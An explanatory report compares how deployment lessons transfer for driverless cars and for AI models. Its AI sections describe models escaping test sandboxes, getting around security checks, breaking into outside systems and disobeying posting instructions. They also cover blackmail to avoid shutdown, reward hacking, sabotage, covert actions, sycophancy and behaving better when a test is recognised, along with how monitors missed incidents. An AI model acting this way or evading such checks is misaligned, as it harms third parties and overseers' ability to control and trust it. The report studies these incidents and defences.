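Cruise, owned by General Motors, took nearly the opposite approach to Waymo by concentrating on difficult streets from early on. In 2017 its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, estimated that a minute of testing in San Francisco was about as valuable as an hour in the suburbs. That implies a transfer rate of about one sixtieth from easy roads to hard ones, though Vogt had an obvious interest in a low figure.

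On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but it was the wrong response when a person was trapped underneath. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

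This would have been hard to predict from the everyday crash data. Teoh and colleagues judged that Cruise's car was, or may have been, the main cause in 9 of its 41 driverless crashes, compared with 10 of 64 for Waymo. With so few crashes, that difference could easily be due to chance. Cruise had more crashes than Waymo in 2023, but the researchers had no comparable mileage data for Cruise, so they couldn't calculate its crash rate.

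Tesla has tried to move from supervised driving to driverless taxis. For years its customers have used driver-assistance software that steers and brakes while they watch the road. They have driven billions of miles with it in far more varied places than Waymo serves, which should reveal many unusual situations. In June 2025 Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin, at first with an employee in the passenger seat.

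But a good supervised record depends partly on the driver, just as a writing assistant's record depends partly on the user who checks its drafts. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles and drivers catch 99 out of 100 of them. The cars will crash once every million miles, but without drivers they would crash a hundred times as often. Tesla can learn from supervised use by studying when drivers take over, as Waymo did with its test drivers, but it has to work out which takeovers prevented a crash and which mistakes customers missed.

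Tesla's robotaxis have no crash rate that can be compared with Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues say that other companies publish very little mileage data or none, and no federal rule requires them to publish it. A California State Assembly document describes Waymo as the only company with a permit to deploy self-driving cars in the state.

### Counting deaths

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate a low death rate. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

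Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths. At the rate for human drivers, that means 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test driving alone before releasing them.

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles, just short of the smaller figure, and it has certainly passed that figure since. But the calculation assumes no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing one person. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes.

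The published data on deaths are encouraging but not yet conclusive. Human drivers in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or roughly six over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had three crashes involving death or serious injury, where human drivers would have had 58. If all three were fatal, that would still be half the expected six, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time by chance. If only one was fatal, the chance of doing that well would be about 2%.

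Waymo would need about 60 years to drive 8.8 billion miles at its average pace over the 18 months to June 2026, although its growing fleet could shorten that. Its record also combines many versions of its software, and each version will probably be replaced before it has driven that far.

### Why driving is a favourable case

A driving mistake can kill someone, so driverless taxis aren't a low-stakes use. But a single crash rarely kills more than a few people, and crashes happen often enough to produce useful statistics. Waymo's record includes about 180 crashes with injuries, enough to compare cities and types of collision. A developer trying to prevent a once-in-a-decade disaster would have no comparable record to learn from.

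Operators can also withdraw cars quickly. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that emergency officials in the state can have a company direct its driverless fleet out of an area within two minutes. In terms of Christiano's formula, one decision can do only limited harm, and few decisions pass before someone can intervene. But cars that share software can fail together, as the seven in the Bay Area did in May. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that Waymo had to pull its cars off the roads during a blackout in San Francisco.

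A later RAND study found that releasing self-driving cars when they are only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. That argument works only if later improvements can outweigh early losses, which is a reasonable assumption for cars because no early crash can prevent those improvements.

Waymo's moves from city to city changed the difficulty of driving much more than the harm one mistake could do. Driving on freeways increased both, since crashes at higher speeds are more severe, but Waymo could still take its cars off freeways and try again. If an AI system helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, withdrawing the system wouldn't contain the outbreak.

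## What AI developers have learned from deployment

Developers of chatbots and agents have nothing comparable to Waymo's crash statistics. Most of the evidence of what they learn from deployment comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of their own failures. In those accounts, real use keeps revealing faults that tests missed, and tests built from one set of faults rarely detect the next. The companies' routines for finding and fixing faults seem to have stayed useful longer than those tests.

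### Misuse that OpenAI hadn't expected

OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its language model GPT-3 in June 2020. It had studied disinformation campaigns beforehand, so its rules and detection systems focused on dangers such as political propaganda and malware. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company later stopped hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

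As a safeguard, OpenAI limited the length of the texts GPT-3 could produce, because people running earlier influence campaigns had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study found that the limit had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk. Academic tests didn't match real use well either. Some used multiple-choice questions, for example, while customers were asking the model to write.

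OpenAI responded by building its own measures of toxic text and its own classifiers, which it then used to clean the training data for later models. In this case, OpenAI did apply a lesson from one system to the next. But the lesson was about offensive text, which is common and easy to see, and a developer can tolerate some offensive text getting through while it learns.

### The flattering update

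In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's review.

The GPT-4o update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and it released the update on the basis of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to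 Fortune (2025).

A bigger user trial probably wouldn't have helped. OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and it believes this made the model more agreeable. The trial relied partly on the same ratings. In a much simplified form, what they measure is

approval = usefulness + flattery.

If an update loses one point for usefulness but gains three for flattery, its total score rises by two. Testing with more users would have helped OpenAI measure that rise more precisely, but wouldn't have shown how much came from usefulness and how much from flattery. The trial was a poor check on the training because both erred in the same direction.

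OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on a Friday. By Sunday it could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was quick, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If a fault seriously hurt one user in a million (an invented rate), it would hurt about 500 people in a week.

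OpenAI also learned from the episode that many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier. More laboratory testing wouldn't have revealed this, because it is a fact about users rather than the model.

Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also decided that problems such as deception and unreliability could block a launch. Previously it had mostly measured them to track progress. Letting a tester's unease stop a launch is a much more general safeguard than a test for sycophancy alone, and it should work for systems that have little in common with a chatbot. OpenAI could have learned this before release, since some of its testers had already noticed the problem.

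### A model that kept trying

In 2026, OpenAI let some of its staff use an unreleased model that could work by itself for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI reported in its July account of long-running models that when this model met a barrier, it often kept looking for a way past it, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user.

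In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the benchmark it was working on had instructions to submit results publicly. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then followed the benchmark's instructions. In another case, it tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and deliberately worked around a security check that had stopped it. OpenAI's controls mostly judged one action at a time, but a long-running model can take a series of steps that each look acceptable and together lead to something nobody would have approved.

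OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Short conversations are a poor test for this, so a developer could see almost no failures in chat and still be unprepared for longer jobs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model loses track of an instruction once in every 100 hours of work, on average. It would do so in about one in 600 ten-minute chats, but in about a quarter of 30-hour runs.

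After these failures, OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from them. It trained the model to retain instructions for longer and built a monitor that follows the whole run, pauses it if something looks wrong and alerts the user. OpenAI says that doing better on the tests based on real incidents led to safer behaviour in use, but it gives no figures. Supporters of gradual deployment would expect this result.

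To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. One of those was a command to stop every program on the machine that the model had permission to stop. The machine was only a workspace, so the harm would probably have been limited, but it was avoided by luck, because the command timed out.

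OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. Without the number of runs, we can't calculate how strong that evidence is. The replays were also a fairly easy test, since they used the same tasks that had prompted the safeguards.

In this case, OpenAI's older tests did not transfer to a model that worked for much longer, but its routine of watching, pausing and repairing did transfer from a flattering chatbot to an agent with quite different faults. This time OpenAI also began with a few users and stopped the model before the public had access. It may have learned to do this from GPT-4o, or it may have been more careful because the model was more powerful.

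Pausing couldn't undo the spread of results that the model had posted in public. OpenAI quickly withdrew them, but other people had already read them, and six later record-setting entries on the benchmark cited them. The results described only a useful technique for training language models, but dangerous information would have spread just as easily.

### Break-ins during testing

Some of the most serious incidents happened while developers were testing their models' hacking abilities. At OpenAI, models running with reduced safeguards escaped from an isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

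On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but they did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that corrected the July one. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some in which the model had internet access, and one of those contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards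 that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and that the models were reckless in pursuing their tasks. A company that stopped at the first explanation might have fixed the network connection and left the models' behaviour unchanged.

Anthropic had seen milder versions of this behaviour before. In a business simulation, one model had called price-fixing unethical and then justified doing it. Another had searched for users' credentials. The company says that the break-ins were a known kind of misalignment, but that they changed its view of how severe the consequences could be. Nothing in its tests before release had led it to expect anything this bad.

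This is some of the most direct evidence from AI itself about whether safety experience transfers. Anthropic had noticed and recorded small faults of the same kind as the large ones, but it still failed to foresee how far the models would go in a harsher setting. The general lesson that models sometimes reason their way towards whatever completes the task was correct and did transfer, but Anthropic couldn't determine from it how much protection it needed.

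Safeguards from ordinary products did better. As is standard in such testing, Anthropic had run these tests without the cybersecurity safeguards it puts on released models. It later checked whether various safeguards would have caught the three main incidents.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers | Prevent misuse of a released model | Would have blocked all three |
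| Classifiers for autonomous coding | Block dangerous actions by agents | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event | Detect sabotage and extreme recklessness | Would have missed the worst incident |

The results from the two sets of classifiers are encouraging, because the classifiers came from everyday products and worked on a more dangerous task. But there were only three incidents, and a classifier that misses 60% of such cases would still catch all three about 6% of the time. The monitors failed, and in the worst incident this was because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to make the same mistake as the model and treat the environment as simulated.

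Anthropic has since built tests that recreate parts of the incidents. In one test, Claude Mythos 5, the model from the worst incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time, but only after stating that the setting was simulated. The setting was indeed simulated, so these rates may not hold in real use.

### Removing the opportunity

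In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got past a restriction to reach data, and got around limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact.

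High-stakes uses of AI can be hard to recognize in advance. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. A mistake on most pages would hardly have mattered, but this page had a form for sending tips to the police.

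Both companies responded partly by restricting internet access. Anthropic cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). OpenAI did the same for training its most advanced models, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026).

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for three stages. The company isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff begin using them, and guards against misuse and misalignment on a large scale after public release. If a model in training reaches the internet, its training stops automatically. Staff can also order a halt that stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

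In Christiano's terms, isolation reduces the maximum harm one action can do, and a fast halt reduces the number of actions the system takes before someone can correct it. Because neither requires guessing what the next fault will be, both should carry over from one model to the next better than a test for a known fault does. Similarly, a hardware interlock on a radiation machine works whatever the bug.

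Limits on internet access carry over less well to release, because customers want agents that can go online. If a model has only worked offline, its developer also has less experience of how it behaves online, so its first real use will be a bigger step. With these limits, OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made their testing and training safer but somewhat less informative. Good simulations could provide some of the missing information, but behaviour is hard to interpret when the model describes the setting as simulated, as has happened with Anthropic's newer models.

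Anthropic's report lists things that went wrong but not how many tasks its models performed, so we can't calculate a failure rate. OpenAI's report describes what the company does to prevent failures, but not how well it works. Both are developers' accounts of their own practice, and neither has a comparison group. To measure what they learned from deployment, we would need a similar developer that tested its models just as hard but didn't deploy them. That developer might have found the same faults later, at lower cost, or not at all.

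In 2026, developers learned more from tests, training and staff use than from public use. OpenAI reasonably counts monitored staff use as iterative deployment, but someone could accept nearly everything it learned from its long-running model and still oppose early public release. The evidence from 2026 mainly supports giving a few people closely monitored access. The case for learning from millions of users rests more on the misuse of GPT-3 and GPT-4o's flattery, which depended on what the public wanted from the models.

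At least one important safeguard came from anticipating a danger rather than experiencing it. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, the first time it had paused any development over safety. It had found that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its own rules, which already committed it to a pause at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of those rules dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Anthropic, which had disclosed similar incidents, argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

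### How lessons pass between developers

Developers share lessons mostly by publishing them. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models*, an early set of guidelines, urged companies to disclose what they learned about safety and misuse. These accounts vary in quality. The software developer Simon Willison found OpenAI's first explanation of the GPT-4o withdrawal "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage, and he especially liked its detail on how OpenAI builds and tests updates (Willison, 2025).

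Publication can also be slow. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In October and again in January, models uploaded files to public hosting services without asking the user. In another incident, a group of agents did much the same despite instructions to use only local files. Either OpenAI didn't fix the fault after finding it, or it found the early cases too late to prevent the others.

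OpenAI has now set itself a deadline of six business days to publish a straightforward case and twelve for one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving other organizations can take longer. Any employee can flag an incident and appeal to senior leaders if colleagues decide against publishing it. The process is voluntary, and security or legal obligations can delay the release of details. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the industry has no common framework with explicit standards for disclosure.

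Anthropic's September assessment contains the clearest evidence that one developer has used another's lesson. One of its new tests is based partly on the attack on Hugging Face, an incident at OpenAI only months earlier. Anthropic also published the full transcript of its own worst incident for others to study. It has given METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. This should be more informative than another company report, because METR can look for incidents that Anthropic missed.

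In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results that August. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it studied from either company, except OpenAI's o3. This well-publicized fault was still common four months after the GPT-4o withdrawal. The exercise also showed that one company's tests can find faults in another's models, which is a modest kind of transfer.

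Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. They share it in confidence, which probably makes them franker but prevents outsiders from finding out what they have shared or whether anyone acted on it.

Legally required incident reports go mainly to governments. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The public can't request the reports, but the office must publish anonymized summaries each year from 2027. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious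 incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Neither law creates an industry-wide warning service like the nuclear industry's INPO.

Both laws also focus on severe harm, so many of the near misses of 2026 probably fell below their thresholds. OpenAI's framework for complying with them covers the models it has released, but it covers models used only internally just "in some cases". Developers have lately been learning the most from internal use and testing.

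Developers could have learned some of these lessons long before the incidents. Isolating untrusted software is an old practice in computer security, and Fried and Sabin write that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Chen accepted that OpenAI had lacked sufficient controls, but said its models had also improved faster than the company expected. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta disclosed a similar incident, so the weakness wasn't limited to OpenAI.

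Faster detection might have helped them all. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, but the company didn't discover it until August. If it had found and published the case at once, its testing partner could have checked the network settings, and other developers would have had several months' warning that a model in a test might reach the real internet and attack what it found there.

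## Whether safe behaviour trained in chat carries over to agents

Developers build many of the safety lessons they learn from deployment into their models' training. For years, most of that training consisted of conversations. If the resulting behaviour holds when a model uses tools or the stakes are higher, low-stakes chat helps prepare the model, as well as its developer, for high-stakes deployment. In experiments, some safe behaviour has carried over almost completely and some hardly at all.

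### How safety training works

A developer first trains a model to predict enormous amounts of text, which gives it broad knowledge but no settled way of behaving. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on examples of good answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to many requests, a scoring system rates the responses, and training makes highly rated ones more likely. In safety training, the scores often come from people's preferences or from a second model trained to predict them.

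Training directly corrects only the behaviour that comes up during training. Suppose a model learns in chat to refuse when users ask for other people's medical records. It may have learned not to disclose private records, or just to write an apology when a message looks like that kind of request. Both rules produce the same answers in chat, so chat scores can't show which one the model learned. The difference appears only when the model can search a hospital's database, because a model that has only learned to apologize can still run the search.

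*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind the hope that training will generalize. The first is that good behaviour will continue when tools and other software are added around the model, and the second is that it will continue in real situations that training didn't include. Either assumption can fail while the other holds.

Anthropic ran into this problem with its Claude 4 models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of the models' training against harmful behaviour had consisted of chats without tools. This had been enough for models used mostly for chat. But in a fictional scenario where the model handled a company's email and learned that it was about to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent the shutdown. Anthropic's shorter account of the same research,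 *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause of such behaviour was a gap in the safety training, rather than Anthropic accidentally rewarding it. More reinforcement learning made the models behave better. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. In unfamiliar settings, the model seems to have relied partly on what it had learned from general text, which includes a lot of fiction about dangerous AI.

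### Refusing in words and acting anyway

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched versions of the same harmful requests, with and without tools. In chat, the models refused 44% to 76% of them. With tools, 10% to 52% of the requests a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call, such as retrieving protected data or skipping a required approval.

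Part of this gap may be ordinary inconsistency, since the wording differed between versions and a model that refuses a request once may not refuse it again. But Gupta and colleagues also found that an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring the signal prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

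*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six larger models, mostly with requests designed to trick them into misusing sensitive data. With ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted nothing forbidden in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the others. It scored better mainly because it made no tool calls in 74% of runs, which is safe but not what people want from an agent. When the models did use tools, all six stayed within the rules only 11% to 24% of the time.

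Adding a few sentences about checking authorization raised GPT-5.2's score from 31% to 73%, so instructions can make up for some of what training left out. Even with those sentences, in 219 runs across the six models, the model refused in words but had attempted the forbidden action.

Agents also have to detect dangers that a chat user would usually describe. *SEAM* (2026) gave computer-using agents tasks whose harm was apparent only from the screen. Adding one sentence about the hazard to the user's instructions cut the rate of harmful actions by 16 to 81 percentage points in ten general-purpose set-ups. The models evidently had the information they needed to avoid the harm but didn't connect it without that sentence. Proprietary models rarely took harmful actions but also left much of the harmless work undone.

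### Narrow training with broad effects

Lessons can also transfer much further than developers want. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The model then gave dangerous advice, lied about facts and praised Nazis in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Training on secure code did not have this effect. In the original tests, training on the same flawed code didn't either when users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The model apparently learned something about the kind of character that would secretly write flawed code, as well as how to write it.

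Anthropic found a similar effect in a more realistic setting. Its November 2025 study, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, examined reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. For example, a model can end a program before the tests run, so that it appears to pass. The researchers gave models information about such tricks and trained them on coding tasks, taken from Anthropic's real training, where the tricks worked. The models learned to cheat. They also began to fake good behaviour, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals, though nobody had trained them to.

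The researchers then took a model that had learned to cheat and gave it ordinary safety training in the form of conversations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model's misbehaviour fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some agent tests. A developer who had tested the model only in chat would have thought the problem was solved. This is some of the best evidence on the question, because it compares the same model after the same training in both settings.

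Three remedies helped in Anthropic's study. One was to stop the model from reward hacking, and another was to make the safety training more varied. The third was inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this task. The model still cheats, but it no longer seems to learn that it is the sort of AI that breaks rules. Inoculation prompting reduced the broader misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

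In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. Broad misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, but not when the researchers closed the loopholes, and inoculation prompting prevented most of it. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in another replication, so its effect may depend on details of the model or the training.

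Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. Afterwards the model said it approved of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. But when it later learned to reward hack, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. In this case, the model's stated beliefs were a poor guide to how further training would affect it.

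Safety training can also hide a problem instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. The model gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 22% when the instructions asked for answers formatted like code. In another experiment, they trained a model on poisonous fish recipes mixed with harmless recipes for other dishes. It behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

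Training on good conversations worked better when it came after the bad training. With 10,000 good conversations, misaligned answers fell to 0.41%, even when the prompt resembled the insecure code. These experiments were small and used deliberately bad data, so the rates don't apply to commercial models. But a tester who didn't know about the recipes would have had little reason to ask about fishing.

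*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned four small models on good behaviour in one context and found that they misbehaved more in a closely matched one. The effect was narrow, and general safety tests mostly missed it.

### Training that did carry over

After the blackmail results, Anthropic first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of scenarios much like the test, using only runs in which the model had behaved well. Misbehaviour on three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the model reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

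Examples less similar to the tests worked even better. In these, a user had an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice in an ordinary chat, without using tools or facing a dilemma of its own. Training on about 3 million tokens (pieces of words) of these chats cut misbehaviour in the agent tests to about 1%. Training on near-copies of the tests took 28 times as much data to reach the same rate. The chats also improved behaviour more than the near-copies did on a broader automated assessment, which suggests that the model had learned more than how to pass the blackmail test.

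Since Claude Haiku 4.5, no Claude model has blackmailed anyone in Anthropic's test. This is slightly weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The test was therefore a good measure of safety for Opus 4.5, but less so for Sonnet 4.5.

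In *SIGMA*, a study from outside Anthropic, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, write ethical dilemmas based on a document describing how it should behave. They then trained the model on its best answers, all in single-turn chat. They compared this with deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that teaches a model to reason about written rules before it responds.

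| Training, all in chat | Agent test | Before | After | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on dilemmas (Kutasov and colleagues) | Blackmail, sabotage and framing | 22% | about 1% | about 5% |
| Self-written dilemmas (Zhang and colleagues) | Blackmail, leaks and murder | 79.1% | 3.8% | 5% |
| Deliberative alignment (Zhang and colleagues) | Blackmail, leaks and murder | 79.1% | 11.6% | 15% |
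| Self-written dilemmas (Zhang and colleagues) | Carrying out harmful requests (score out of 100) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 65% |

Chat training nearly eliminated misbehaviour in tests where the model had to act but faced a dilemma like those in its training conversations. The same training was much less effective when users asked the agent to do harm. So transfer may depend more on whether the new situation requires the same kind of judgement than on whether the model has tools.

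OpenAI has also reported broad transfer. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution about irreversible harm. The resulting model did better than one trained for just as long without those conversations on 44 of 53 independent tests, including one of deceptive tool use, and significantly worse on three. When the new conversations were only about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 14% to 40%, so it still cheated often.

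OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well and another on documents about AIs behaving badly. The two copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. The difference mostly disappeared in chat tests, and in agent tests neither copy differed clearly from a model trained on no such documents. Anthropic, by contrast, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs.

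The difference may be due to whether safety training came afterwards. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that documents about a model's intended values change what it learns from later safety training. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so the documents had little later training to influence.

New failures have also appeared as developers fixed the old ones. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more kinds of failure by leading models in high-stakes simulations, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

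### When a model recognizes a test

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of training models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. They used deliberative alignment to teach models principles against such behaviour. On 26 kinds of test unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. The training transferred well to these tests, though some serious failures remained.

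But the models often noted in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models behaved better if they believed they were being tested and worse if they didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognizing tests. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes a similar pattern in the original blackmail research, where Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real.

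We can write the rate that a test measures as

measured rate = r × t + (1 − r) × u.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognizes as tests and 10% of those it doesn't. If it recognizes 80% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 2.8%. If training raises the share it recognizes to 98%, the measured rate falls to about 1.2%, although the model behaves no better in situations it takes to be real.

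Newer models can recognize tests without mentioning it. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). But Opus 4.6 brought up being tested unasked in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Counting only these unprompted remarks would have suggested that models were getting worse at recognizing tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined internally distinguished test prompts from real ones, though imperfectly.

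Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. This may have contributed to the break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests.

High-stakes behaviour is especially hard to test because the model has good reason to suspect a test. A developer can make a realistic test of newsletter writing from real newsletters, but few models run power grids, so a request to run one looks suspicious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that the model would probably be just as suspicious in real deployment if the tasks were the same, in which case the test would still be a fair guide. That is reassuring only if suspicion makes the model careful, and only until high-stakes work becomes so routine that the model stops suspecting a test.

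### Raising the stakes

Giving a model tools doesn't in itself raise the stakes. Several experiments in 2026 did vary the stakes, though only in simulations. *ContextAdapt* (2026) gave 12 models professional dilemmas with either minor or serious consequences. In 101 of 144 combinations of model, profession and value, the stakes changed the share of appropriate responses by no more than 20 percentage points. Of the rest, models did better at high stakes in 38 and worse in five. For example, several models reliably disclosed medical information when leaving it out could do serious harm, but often didn't when the harm seemed minor. In one of the five combinations where models did worse, Gemma 3 27B's share of appropriate responses fell from 92.5% at low stakes to 30% at high stakes.

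On this evidence, a model is more likely to become more careful than less careful when it moves from low-stakes use to serious situations. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) suggests that this is because mentions of medical or financial danger trigger a model's safety training more strongly. But models don't respond to stakes consistently. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), adding consequences to bets made some models more cautious and left others unchanged. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that multiplying all the payoffs in simple games shifted the behaviour of five models in different and often opposite directions.

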